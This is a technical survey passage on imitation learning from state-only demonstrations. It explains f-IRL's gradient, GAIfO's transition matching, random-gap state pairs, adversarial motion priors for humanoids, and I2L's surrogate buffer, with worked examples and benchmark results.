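Unlike the methods above, which produce only policies, Ni and colleagues' f-IRL also produces a stationary reward. It represents the reward as a neural network r_θ(s) that takes only the state as input, and adjusts the parameters θ until the best policy for that reward visits each state about as often as the demonstrator did.

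To do this, it needs to know how a change in the reward would change the visits. Ni and colleagues consider episodes of T steps and a policy that is optimal for r_θ with an entropy bonus of temperature α. They write the probability of a trajectory τ as

ρ_θ(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp( Σ_t r_θ(s_t)/α ),

where p(τ) is the product of the start probability and the transition probabilities along τ. Among trajectories with equal p(τ), those with more total reward are more likely.

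This formula is exact when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random it also makes lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do. For example, suppose an episode lasts one step and "go" reaches B half the time. As the reward for B grows, the formula's probability of reaching B approaches 1, although no policy can raise it above one half. The simulated robots in the paper's benchmark have deterministic physics, so the problem does not arise there.

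The state distribution ρ_θ(s) is the average number of visits to s per episode, divided by T. The loss is L(θ) = D_f(ρ_E||ρ_θ), and the paper's main theorem gives its gradient:

∇L = (1/(αT)) cov( Σ_t h_f(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t) ), with h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

The covariance is taken over trajectories of the current policy. Since h_f decreases as u grows, a gradient descent step raises the reward on trajectories through states that the demonstrator visited more often than the learner did.

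The proof has three steps:

1. By the chain rule, ∇L = ∫ h_f(ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s)) ∇ρ_θ(s) ds. The function h_f appears because it is the derivative of ρ_θ f(ρ_E/ρ_θ) with respect to ρ_θ.
2. Raising the reward at one state s* makes each trajectory more likely in proportion to its visits to s*, and normalisation subtracts the average effect. The derivative of ρ_θ(s) with respect to r_θ(s*) is therefore the covariance between the numbers of visits to s and s*, divided by αT.
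3. Substituting this into the first expression and adding up over s and s* turns the visit counts into the two sums over time in the theorem.

A one-step version of the two-state world illustrates the gradient. The learner starts in A, "go" always works, α = 1, and the reward is 0 in A and θ in B. At θ = 0 the learner ends up in B half the time, while the demonstrator ends up there 90% of the time. The density ratios are 1.8 in B and 0.2 in A.

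| Divergence | h_f(u) | Gradient at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u | −0.40 |
| Reverse KL | 1 − ln u | −0.55 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −ln(1 + u) | −0.21 |

Ni and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles its gradient. For the forward KL, the covariance is ½ × (−1.8) − (−1) × ½ = −0.4. All three gradients raise θ until the learner's share of B reaches 0.9, at θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Both ratios are then 1, so h_f is the same in every state and the covariance is zero.

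This also explains how f-IRL ends up with a stationary reward. A perfect discriminator outputs ½ everywhere at that point, as in GAIL, but f-IRL uses it only for the ratio in the updates. The reward is a separate network, r_θ, which keeps the value of 2.2 that the updates built up.

With a recording, f-IRL repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and collect trajectories.
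2. Train a discriminator D(s) to separate the demonstrator's states from the learner's.
3. Estimate the density ratio as D(s)/(1 − D(s)) and use it to compute the gradient.
4. Change θ by a small step down the gradient.

If a designer supplies a target density instead of a recording, a density model of the learner's states replaces the discriminator. With the reverse KL, the target density doesn't have to be normalised, because multiplying ρ_E by a constant only adds a constant to h_f, which leaves the covariance unchanged.

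The theorem assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward. Training a new policy to optimality after every reward update would be very slow, so Ni and colleagues train the previous policy for only ten more episodes each time.

### Results under shared dynamics

Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on four simulated robots, with the same dynamics for demonstrator and learner. The table gives the learner's return as a fraction of the demonstrator's after training on a single demonstration, averaged over three random seeds. MaxEnt IRL is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and f-MAX-RKL is the reverse-KL form of Ghasemipour and colleagues' adversarial method. Ni and colleagues gave both methods state-only rewards.

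| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX-RKL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL are practically level on three of the robots, so the case for f-IRL over MaxEnt IRL comes down to Ant. There, the forward-KL version earned 4,860 with a standard deviation of 303, and MaxEnt IRL earned 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721. With only three seeds, a spread that large suggests that some MaxEnt IRL runs failed and others did well. With 16 demonstrations the two methods scored 0.84 and 0.81, which is hardly a difference.

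The adversarial baseline, f-MAX-RKL, did clearly worse on three robots, but Ni and colleagues also found it extremely sensitive to its settings. Its score on HalfCheetah was 0.71 with 1 demonstration, 0.41 with 4, and 0.65 with 16. They also ran AIRL, which scored at most 0.19 on any robot even after a lot of tuning. By contrast, f-IRL used almost the same settings for all four robots.

New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned between 0.82 and 1.02 of the demonstrator's return, averaged over the three versions of f-IRL, so the rewards were stationary. Policies trained on MaxEnt IRL's rewards did about as well, earning between 0.79 and 0.96. None of this tests direct matching under different dynamics, and neither does the experiment with the disabled ant, which used reward transfer.

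### Later methods

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) develop the explicit reward further in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They argue that the forward-KL version of f-IRL maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, as other non-adversarial methods do, and object that all these methods lack control over the size of each reward update. Their framework restricts the update to a region where the likelihood is certain to rise, provided the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. The practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates this with adaptive step sizes. They report that it matches or beats the best existing methods on simulated robots and a task of modelling animal behaviour.

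The claimed equivalence is exact for one-step episodes. In the example above, both gradients equal the difference between the two agents' shares of B, apart from the sign. The equivalence fails in longer episodes because f-IRL's covariance also depends on which states occur together in a trajectory. Suppose the learner follows the two-step paths A–B, B–C and A–C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the demonstrator follows the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Both updates raise the reward of B. For each unit of that increase, the likelihood update lowers the rewards of A and C by 0.5 each, while the forward-KL update lowers them by 0.22 and 0.78. Both updates stop when the state distributions match, so if the learner can reach the demonstrator's distribution, the difference affects only the intermediate steps. Otherwise, the two methods may converge to different results.

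Comparisons between the two approaches also disagree. Ni and colleagues found that f-IRL did better than MaxEnt IRL on Ant, but *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports that its likelihood-based method beat f-IRL and other baselines on most tasks, also with a single demonstration. *IL-SOAR* (2025) suggests that exploration matters as well. In its experiments, two state-only methods, one that minimises the reverse KL and one that maximises likelihood, both improved with an added exploration technique based on four critic networks that estimate future returns. The benefit was clearest on the more complex robots, Ant and Humanoid.

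Other successors do not learn a reward. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, summarise each agent's behaviour by the features it is expected to encounter, and adjust the learner's policy directly to make the two summaries match. Their method does not need the demonstrator's actions and can learn from a single demonstration. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies state matching to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The states are partly denoised samples, and the method minimises an f-divergence at each noise level.

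*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original f-IRL as a baseline, adding its reward to the task's own reward with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The best weight was 1 for a simulated swimmer but only 0.01 for HalfCheetah and Ant. This is much easier than learning from a recording alone, because the task's reward can make up for a poor match.

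### The gradient when the target is out of reach

Direct matching would run f-IRL under the learner's dynamics, P_L, where the demonstrator's state distribution may be unreachable. The exact gradient averages only over the learner's trajectories, so states the learner never visits contribute no samples, however much time the demonstrator spent in them.

Suppose the learner can reach only some of the demonstrated states, and the reachable ones hold a fraction c of ρ_E's probability. Dividing ρ_E by c on those states gives a proper distribution over them. This multiplies h_f by a constant for the forward KL and adds a constant to it for the reverse KL, so the gradient's direction stays the same. In effect, the exact gradient for either divergence drops the unreachable part of the target and scales up the rest.

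One of Ni and colleagues' experiments happens to involve such a target. They trained a simulated arm with a reach of 0.21 to match a bell-shaped distribution of fingertip positions, centred 0.21 from the arm's base with a standard deviation of 0.05, so more than half of the target lies beyond the arm's reach. Across this target and a second one with two peaks, the forward-KL version of f-IRL beat the baselines on forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon version beat them on reverse KL. To measure these divergences, Ni and colleagues kept only target samples within the observation space. Discarding the rest is harmless here, because matching the reachable part of the target still brings the fingertip to the right edge.

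Matching visited states can do real harm when the states the learner can reach are unrepresentative of the demonstration. Consider a learner with a top speed of 3 metres per second and a demonstrator that accelerates evenly from 0 to 5 in one second, then holds 5 for nine more. If the state is just the speed, the learner can reach only the states in the first 0.6 seconds of the recording. The demonstrator spent equal time at each speed in that period, so the closest match under any f-divergence spreads the learner's time evenly over speeds from 0 to 3. The learner could achieve this by accelerating gently for the whole ten seconds, averaging 1.5 metres per second, although it could have run at 3 for most of the time. The total variation distance is at least 0.94, so the return bound allows the learner to lose almost the entire range of possible returns.

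When the target is unreachable, the reward can also keep growing indefinitely. In the one-step example, suppose the learner's "go" works only half the time. The learner's share of B then can't exceed 0.5, so the forward-KL gradient, which equals that share minus 0.9, is at most −0.4, and every update raises θ. The same happens with any unreachable target if the reward can be any function of the state, because the closest reachable distribution lies on the edge of the polytope, and a policy with an entropy bonus only approaches the edge as the rewards grow without limit. Ni and colleagues restrict the network's output to between −10 and 10, so in such a case those bounds would largely determine the size of the reward.

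Likelihood-based methods have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues equate the likelihood with the gap between the demonstrator's return and the learner's best entropy-augmented return, but this assumes shared dynamics. In the two-state world with a reward of c in B, the demonstrator earns 9c and the learner can earn at most 8.18c plus a limited entropy bonus. Raising c therefore increases the gap without limit but doesn't make the learner better at reaching B.

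The benchmark results come from a modified gradient. Ni and colleagues found that the exact one gives little guidance when the learner is still far from the demonstrator, so they compute the covariance over a half-and-half mixture of the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories. Writing H and G for the two sums over time in the theorem, we can split this covariance into

½ cov_L(H,G) + ½ cov_E(H,G) + ¼ (mean_E H − mean_L H)(mean_E G − mean_L G).

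The last term raises the reward on the demonstrator's trajectories and lowers it on the learner's, including in states the learner has never visited. It has the same direction as the MaxEnt IRL update. With a single demonstration, the middle term is zero because every demonstrator trajectory in the mixture is the same. If the learner's states are also far from the demonstrator's, the forward-KL version of the first term is close to zero, and f-IRL's update becomes a rescaled MaxEnt IRL update.

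Ni and colleagues call the mixed gradient unbiased at convergence because the two trajectory distributions then match. If ρ_E is unreachable under P_L, the distributions can never match, and the bias should persist to the end of training. This is an inference from the formula, since Ni and colleagues used the mixed gradient only where the learner and demonstrator had the same dynamics.

The bias could be useful. In the speed example, it raises the reward at 5 metres per second, a speed the learner never reaches. If the network extrapolates smoothly, the reward at 3 may rise above the reward at lower speeds, and the learner will run as fast as it can. If the network instead gives each speed an independent value, the reward at 5 does not affect the learner. The learner's behaviour therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the choice of f-divergence does not control.

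## The view that consecutive states should be matched

In the speed example, the learner that best matched the demonstrator's states accelerated gently for ten seconds, although the demonstrator had passed through the same speeds in 0.6 seconds. A state distribution records how long an agent spends at each speed but not how quickly it gets from one speed to the next. Pairs of consecutive states record both speeds, and so the change between them. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the demonstrator gains 0.5 metres per second per step, while the gentle learner gains 0.03. The two agents have no pair in common, so comparing transition distributions, ρ(s,s'), shows a difference that comparing state distributions does not.

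### What pairs restore

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) argue in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that a discriminator should receive pairs of consecutive states. Their example is the ring, on which two agents travel in opposite directions but have the same state distribution. Pairs also reveal differences in speed. An agent that goes round the ring clockwise but waits one time step in every state still spends a third of its time in each. However, half of its pairs have the form (s,s), which the demonstrator never produces.

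Order comes back too. Dividing ρ(s,s') by ρ(s) gives the probability of each next state, and if that probability depends only on the current state, it generates whole sequences from the start distribution. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, derive a related identity for episodes of T steps. If we add up the reverse KL divergences between the two agents' pairs, one time step at a time, then

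Σ_i D(ρ_L(s_i,s_{i+1})||ρ_E(s_i,s_{i+1})) = D(ρ_L(s_0,…,s_T)||ρ_E(s_0,…,s_T)) + Σ_i D(ρ_L(s_i)||ρ_E(s_i)).

The first term on the right compares complete state sequences, and the second compares the states at each time step. Boborzi and colleagues' method minimises only the first term, using learned density models instead of a discriminator. The objectives with and without the second term have the same minimum when the learner can match the demonstrator perfectly. When it can't, the second term may make them favour different policies.

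### GAIfO

The standard algorithm for matching consecutive states is GAIfO, which Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*. They reason that the learner should reproduce the demonstrator's effect on the environment rather than its actions, so their reward depends on s and s' instead of s and a. They then repeat Ho and Ermon's proof with transition distributions in place of state-action distributions.

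In practice, GAIfO is GAIL with pairs (s,s') as the discriminator's input, so the reward becomes −ln(1 − D(s,s')). (Torabi and colleagues label the classes the other way round, so their reward is −ln D.) With a perfect discriminator, the reward equals

ln(1 + ρ_E(s,s')/ρ_L(s,s')).

Suppose a learner on the ring can move either way and chooses at random, while the demonstrator always moves clockwise. A perfect discriminator of single states outputs ½ everywhere, so the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in both directions. A perfect discriminator of pairs of consecutive states outputs 2/3 for clockwise steps and 0 for anticlockwise ones. The rewards are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, so the learner soon learns to move clockwise.

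Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated pendulums and walking robots that shared the demonstrator's dynamics. It performed about as well as GAIL, which also uses the demonstrator's actions. Another method, which rewards the learner for resembling the demonstrator at the same moment, did badly on Hopper and Walker2d, perhaps because their movements are cyclic. GAIfO pools pairs of consecutive states over time, so the learner doesn't have to stay in sync with the demonstration.

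They also tried demonstrations recorded as images. A single image doesn't show velocity, so they gave the discriminator three consecutive frames. GAIfO no longer performed as well as the demonstrator, but it matched an agent that learned from the same kind of images using the task's true reward.

### What pairs leave out under shared dynamics

A pair shows that the agent got from s to s' but not how. Many combinations of joint forces can produce the same change of pose in a robotic hand, for example. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, measure what this costs. They use the inverse dynamics ρ(a|s,s'), the probability that an agent took action a given that it moved from s to s'. If both agents have the same dynamics, then

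D(ρ_L(s,a)||ρ_E(s,a)) = D(ρ_L(s,s')||ρ_E(s,s')) + D(ρ_L(a|s,s')||ρ_E(a|s,s')).

A method with access to the demonstrator's actions minimizes the left side. GAIfO minimizes only the first term on the right (strictly, its Jensen-Shannon counterpart). The last term is called the "inverse dynamics disagreement".

To prove the identity, we write the KL divergence between the joint distributions of (s,a,s') in two ways. Factoring each joint distribution as ρ(s,a)P(s'|s,a) gives the left side, because the shared P cancels. Factoring it as ρ(s,s')ρ(a|s,s') gives the right side. The disagreement is zero when transitions are deterministic and only one action leads from s to each s', since (s,s') then determines the action.

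When different actions can cause the same transition, the learner's actions can differ from the demonstrator's even if their state transitions match perfectly. Suppose the demonstrator cycles through three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. In state 1, actions a and b both always lead to state 2, and the demonstrator always chooses a. A learner that chooses a and b equally often produces the same sequence of states, so the transition distributions match. But if we count all steps equally, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the state-action distributions is 0.07. More recordings of states wouldn't help, because both actions lead to the same state. This is harmless if the reward depends only on states. But if b drains the battery faster and the reward penalizes that, the learner receives less reward than the demonstrator on half of its visits to state 1.

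Yang and colleagues can't compute the disagreement without the demonstrator's actions, so they bound it by a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action distribution. Their method, IDDM, is GAIfO with added bonuses for varied actions and varied states. In the three-state cycle, these bonuses favour an even split between a and b, which is a sensible guess when nothing distinguishes them. But the bound is uninformative there because the learner sometimes takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. This makes the reverse KL disagreement infinite, so the constant has to be infinite too.

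In a grid world, they varied how many actions could produce each move. With one action per move, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward, as the theory predicts, and GAIL's lead grew with the number of actions. They then compared the methods on standard control tasks, again with the same dynamics for demonstrator and learner. The table gives average returns on the four harder tasks.

| Method | What it compares | Double pendulum | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
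|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO-s | Single states | 1,089 | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |
| GAIfO | Pairs of states | 4,241 | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| IDDM | Pairs, plus entropy bonuses | 9,360 | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| GAIL | States and actions | 9,175 | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| Demonstrator | | 9,319 | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

The evidence for matching pairs rather than single states is clearest on HalfCheetah. On Hopper the two perform about equally, on the double pendulum GAIfO's standard deviation exceeds its mean, and on Ant both versions fail. These states include velocities, so pairs add less information. The entropy bonuses made a much bigger difference than the pairs did. The table also conflicts with Torabi and colleagues' results, in which GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL on Hopper, because here GAIfO's reward was less than a third of GAIL's.

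When the dynamics differ, P no longer cancels in the proof, and the left side gains the term

E_L[ D(P_L(·|s,a)||P_E(·|s,a)) ],

the average difference between the next states that the same action produces for the two agents. A learner that matches the demonstrator's transitions perfectly must therefore have an inverse dynamics disagreement at least as large as this term. That is desirable, because under half the gravity the same stride takes different torques. So the information that pairs leave out, which is a real loss under shared dynamics, is often information that this learner ought to ignore.

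### When the learner cannot make the demonstrated step

The case for matching pairs of consecutive states, or transitions, is strong if the learner can make the same state changes as the demonstrator. In their survey, Burnwal and colleagues associate transition matching with demonstrators that share the learner's dynamics and state matching with those that don't, because a learner with different dynamics may be unable to follow the recorded sequence.

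On the diagonal grid, where the learner can't produce any demonstrated state pair, a perfect discriminator makes GAIfO's reward −ln 1 = 0 at every step. A staircase that stays close to the diagonal then gets the same reward as a path along two edges of the grid. A real discriminator is imperfect and may help by accident if it scores some learner transitions above others, but a more powerful network or longer training removes this help.

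Partial overlap can be misleading as well. Suppose that the learner with a top speed of 3 metres per second can accelerate as fast as the demonstrator and brake to a standstill in one time step. Counting all steps equally, we get the following divergences between transition distributions:

| Learner's behaviour over ten seconds | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Accelerates gently to 3 | 0.69 |
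| Accelerates quickly to 3 and stays there | 0.65 |
| Accelerates quickly to 3, brakes, and starts again | 0.58 |

Matching pairs of consecutive states rejects the gentle acceleration that matching single states favored, but it also ranks repeated stopping and starting above running steadily. The demonstrator never held a speed of 3, so every step that stays at 3 counts as a mistake, while each new start repeats six transitions from the recording.

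### Pairs with random time gaps

Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, also use pairs of states, but they pair each state with a randomly chosen earlier state from the same run rather than always using the previous one. Pairs several steps apart show more about where the agent is going than consecutive pairs, which reveal the moves it can make.

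On the diagonal grid, two steps of a staircase cover the same ground as one step of the demonstrator's path. We could compare learner states two steps apart with demonstrator states one step apart, but in most problems nobody knows the right ratio. Pairing states separated by random gaps removes the need to know it. On a five-cell diagonal, the demonstrator's path contains 10 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and a learner's nine-cell path contains 36. If all pairs count equally, the staircase shares 10 of its 36 pairs with the demonstrator, and the path along the edges shares only the pair of opposite corners. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the demonstrator's pairs is 0.36 for the staircase and 0.66 for the path along the edges, so the discriminator can again reward the better path.

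Żołna and colleagues tested the idea on two grid worlds full of traps, using four types of agent. One moved horizontally or vertically, one like a chess king, one like a knight, and one in a larger set of jumps that included the knight's. They tried all sixteen combinations of demonstrator and learner. In the eight where the two agents shared no moves, learners trained on consecutive states succeeded in at most 5% of attempts. The best learners trained on pairs of states further apart reached high success rates, and a minimum gap of three steps worked best. A variant that averages the discriminator's output over all pairs containing the current state performed similarly. It limits the influence of pairs that the discriminator confidently assigns to the learner, on the assumption that those pairs reflect the learner's moves and not a bad route.

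Single states also worked very well when the agents had no common moves, provided that the learner could sometimes practise without the imitation reward. Longer gaps worked better when recordings were scarce. With 1,000 recorded runs in the fully visible grid world, instead of the usual 10,000, the learners trained on single or consecutive states never passed 50% and usually scored around 20%. Those trained on longer gaps passed 50% in half of the combinations. With unlimited recordings, single states worked almost as well as longer gaps. In a three-dimensional maze, the choice of input made no significant difference once the learner could practise on its own.

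All these learners also received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Without it, every method did worse and the differences between them shrank, although random gaps still did best. Żołna and colleagues also subtracted a constant or the current average from the imitation reward, −ln(1 − D). This reward is always positive, so a learner could otherwise collect more of it by circling the goal than by reaching it.

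Random gaps can also bring back the problem that pairs were meant to solve. Suppose the gap on the three-state ring is one or two steps with equal probability. An agent that was in state 0 is then equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2 whether it moves clockwise or anticlockwise, so the pairs do not show its direction. Routes in the grid worlds rarely looped like this because reaching the goal ended the run. Walking is cyclic, and a gap of about one stride would hide much of what happens within the stride unless each state also records velocities.

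### Human motion and humanoid robots

Robotics researchers still use pairs of consecutive states, even when the demonstrator is a person and the learner is a robot with different limbs, masses and joint limits. In adversarial motion priors (AMP), a discriminator compares the robot's transitions with those in human motion recordings, and its output is added to a task reward. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors*, prefer AMP to tracking a recording frame by frame, which can make the robot unstable when its body and ground contacts differ from the person's.

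In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with only three human recordings, one each of walking, running, and falling and getting up. They first retargeted the recordings, computing robot joint angles that reproduce the person's poses. The robot then learned in simulation from a task reward plus 0.5 times −ln(1 − D(s,s')). The task reward covered speed, smoothness, posture, energy use and falls.

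They used two discriminators because comparing a fallen robot with a walking one teaches it little. One handles recovery and takes over when the robot tilts past a threshold, which the paper gives as about 37° from vertical, although its formula gives 66°. The other handles walking and running and draws more of its examples from the running clip as the commanded speed rises.

The physical robot followed speed commands from −1.5 to 3.0 metres per second and got up from both its front and its back. Lu and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with a robot trained without the discriminators, so we can't tell how much the human recordings contributed. They also describe no check that the robot can physically perform the retargeted motions. Such a check matters less here than it would for a learner with only a recording, because the task reward can still guide the robot when the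 discriminator rejects everything it does.

Retargeting gives the two agents a common set of joint angles, but it doesn't make every motion physically possible. *OmniTrack* (2026) lists the usual defects, such as feet that float, slide or sink into the ground, and attributes them to retargeting that considers geometry but ignores forces. It converts the recordings into physically feasible motions before training the robot to follow them. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) first discards human motions with excessive jerk, poor foot contact, or a centre of mass far outside the feet's support. Neither method relies on a transition discriminator, but the same defects would matter to one, because it could identify the human data from a foot sinking into the floor without considering how the robot walks.

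Other projects constrain the discriminator itself. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output around the recorded transitions. The stated purpose is stable training, but the penalty can also let movements close to the recorded ones score higher than movements far from them. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 retargeted clips of people dodging and a separate discriminator for each of four directions. It trains the discriminators with a squared-error loss whose targets are 1 for human transitions and −1 for the robot's. The loss alone doesn't solve the problem of impossible motions, since a perfect discriminator would still output −1 for every transition that only the robot makes.

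In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) change both the reference motions and the quantities that the discriminator compares. They generate the references by trajectory optimisation, which searches for motions that satisfy a mechanical model. Their discriminator compares momentum, contact forces and centre-of-mass movement over short windows, whereas AMP's compares poses and joint motion. The strongest push the robot could withstand in 80% of trials was 16.7% stronger than with AMP. Its recovery time was 47.9% shorter, and its error in following speed commands was 35.4% lower.

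## The view that the learner should imitate a reachable surrogate

Without a mechanical model like the one behind ADP's reference motions, a learner can look for feasible motions among its own attempts. All of these are possible under P_L because the learner has performed them, and some resemble the recording more than others. This suggests that when the learner cannot match the demonstrator, it can instead imitate a surrogate, which is the nearest behaviour it can produce.

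Imitating the surrogate is an ordinary imitation problem because the surrogate acts in the learner's environment. Its actions are available and have the same effects for both agents, as Ho and Ermon's proof requires. A discriminator also can't distinguish the learner from the surrogate simply by detecting moves that only the demonstrator can make, which is what reduced GAIfO's reward to zero on the diagonal grid.

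Using a surrogate shifts the difficulty to choosing one, because a learner that imitates the surrogate perfectly is still as far from the demonstrator as the surrogate is.

### The bound behind I2L

I2L, short for indirect imitation learning, is the method that Gangwani and Peng built on this idea. It uses AIRL for the imitation itself. AIRL gives the discriminator the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

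where π is the current policy and training adjusts only f. The policy's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), then simplifies to f(s,a) − ln π(a|s), which is f plus an entropy bonus. AIRL needs the action in every pair it compares, so it can't run on a recording of states alone.

The same obstacle appears in the objective. AIRL adjusts f to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's trajectories, which equals, apart from constants,

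E_E[f(s,a)] − ln Z.

The average runs over the demonstrator's state-action distribution, and Z is a normalising factor that depends on f. Without the demonstrator's actions, we can't compute the average. Gangwani and Peng replace it with an average over the surrogate's distribution, ρ_S(s,a), and bound the error. Their argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the slope of f never exceeds L. For any two state-action pairs x and y, f(y) − f(x) ≤ L·||y − x||.
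2. Take any plan that pairs the demonstrator's x with the surrogate's y. Averaging over it gives E_S[f] − E_E[f] ≤ L times the average distance between x and y.
3. This holds for every plan, so it holds for the cheapest one, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance W1.

Rearranging gives the lower bound

E_E[f] ≥ E_S[f] − L·W1(ρ_E,ρ_S).

This step gives a lower bound, although Burnwal and colleagues call it an upper bound. The two sides of the inequality differ by at most 2L·W1, so the bound tightens as the surrogate approaches the demonstrator. In the two-state world, counting only states, suppose f is 1 in B and 0 in A. The demonstrator's average is 0.9. A surrogate that always chooses "go" averages 0.818 and is 0.082 away from the demonstrator, so the bound guarantees only 0.736.

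I2L aims to maximise the lower bound E_S[f] − ln Z − L·W1(ρ_E,ρ_S) over both f and the surrogate. Improving f for a fixed surrogate is ordinary AIRL with the surrogate as demonstrator. Improving the surrogate for a fixed f means moving it closer to the demonstrator while somewhat favouring trajectories with high values of f.

### The buffer and the critic

I2L has no separate network for the surrogate. It stores five of the learner's own trajectories, complete with actions, in a buffer. Gangwani and Peng repeat the following steps throughout training:

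1. Run the current policy in the learner's environment and collect a few trajectories.
2. Train a critic g, with bounded slope, to score the demonstrator's states above the states in the buffer.
3. Score each new trajectory by averaging g over its states, and rescore the buffer with the same critic.
4. If a new trajectory scores higher than the worst one in the buffer, replace the worst one.
5. Train the AIRL discriminator to separate the buffer's state-action pairs from the current policy's.
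6. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward f − ln π.

In the example of the runner with a top speed of 3 metres per second, the demonstrator spends most of its time at 5, so the best critic is g(v) = v and a trajectory's score is its average speed. Accelerating quickly to 3 and staying there scores 2.91. Accelerating gently, which was the closest match under any f-divergence between states, scores 1.5. Repeatedly stopping and starting, which did best when we compared pairs of states, also scores 1.5. The buffer therefore keeps the run that accelerates quickly.

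Gangwani and Peng show that a replacement can only raise the buffer's average score under the current critic. They also describe higher-scoring trajectories as closer to the demonstrator's, which is not always true. Suppose state B makes up 0.818 of the recording but, so far, an average of only 0.7 of the trajectories in the buffer. The critic then scores B above A, so a run with a share of 0.9 in B scores higher than a run with 0.8, although the second is closer to the recording. Once the buffer's average passes 0.818, the retrained critic scores A above B, so the buffer can recover from overshooting.

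Random outcomes also cause a complication, because I2L can keep runs that matched the demonstrator partly by luck. In the two-state world, the learner's "go" works half the time, so about half of its runs leave A at the first attempt. Five such runs would match the demonstrator's distribution perfectly, and I2L would keep them, although no policy of the learner produces that distribution on average. This is harmless here because all five runs contain the right action, "go". In a riskier world, the buffer could fill up with runs in which risky actions happened to succeed. The simulated robots have deterministic physics, so the experiments don't test this.

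### Where the algorithm departs from its derivation

The bound subtracts a penalty based on the distance between distributions of state-action pairs. The recording contains no actions, so the critic compares only states. The distance between state distributions is never larger than the one in the bound, so I2L may subtract too small a penalty and get a value above the true likelihood. The quantity it maximises is therefore not strictly a lower bound.

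For simplicity, Gangwani and Peng also leave out the preference for trajectories that f rates highly. Trajectories then enter the buffer based on distance alone, and multiplying every distance by L doesn't change their ranking. This partly avoids the problem that L is unknown and depends on the task. They suggest treating L as a small constant and absorbing it into the learning rate. But L is the slope of f, so it changes as training changes f, and a faithful version of the algorithm would also have to keep f from becoming steep.

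The derivation doesn't mention different dynamics, and Gangwani and Peng state that the algorithm has "no specific dependence" on whether the two agents share the same dynamics. The original objective does depend on this, because it favours high values of f on the demonstrator's own actions. Suppose the learner is under half the demonstrator's gravity, and a torque of 1 moves its leg exactly as a torque of 2 moves the demonstrator's. A surrogate that reproduces the motion is at distance 0 from the demonstrator in states but at distance 1 in state-action pairs. Minimising the distance in the bound would pull the surrogate toward the wrong torque. Comparing only states therefore gives the learner a better target, although it weakens the proof.

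Gangwani and Peng measured the gap between the two sides of the bound and found that it generally shrank during training. However, they took the state-action pairs for this measurement from separate policies that they had trained on the task's reward in the learner's environment. The measurement therefore shows the buffer approaching a competent agent under P_L, but it doesn't test the bound for the demonstrator who made the recording. They also estimated the state distance between the buffer and the actual recording, and found that it usually fell too.

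### How I2L performed

Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on four simulated robots, with one recording of 1,000 states per robot. The learner's environment differed from the demonstrator's in one way: half the gravity, twice the body density, or three times the friction in every joint. The results in the paper are averages over eight runs with different random seeds, though the conference slides give the number of runs as five. The table shows average returns for I2L and GAIfO.

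| Learner's environment | Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as demonstrator's | I2L | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
| | GAIfO | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| Half gravity | I2L | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |
| | GAIfO | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| Double density | I2L | 3,975 | 1,988 | 1,999 | 3,319 |
| | GAIfO | −234 | 378 | 440 | 3,667 |
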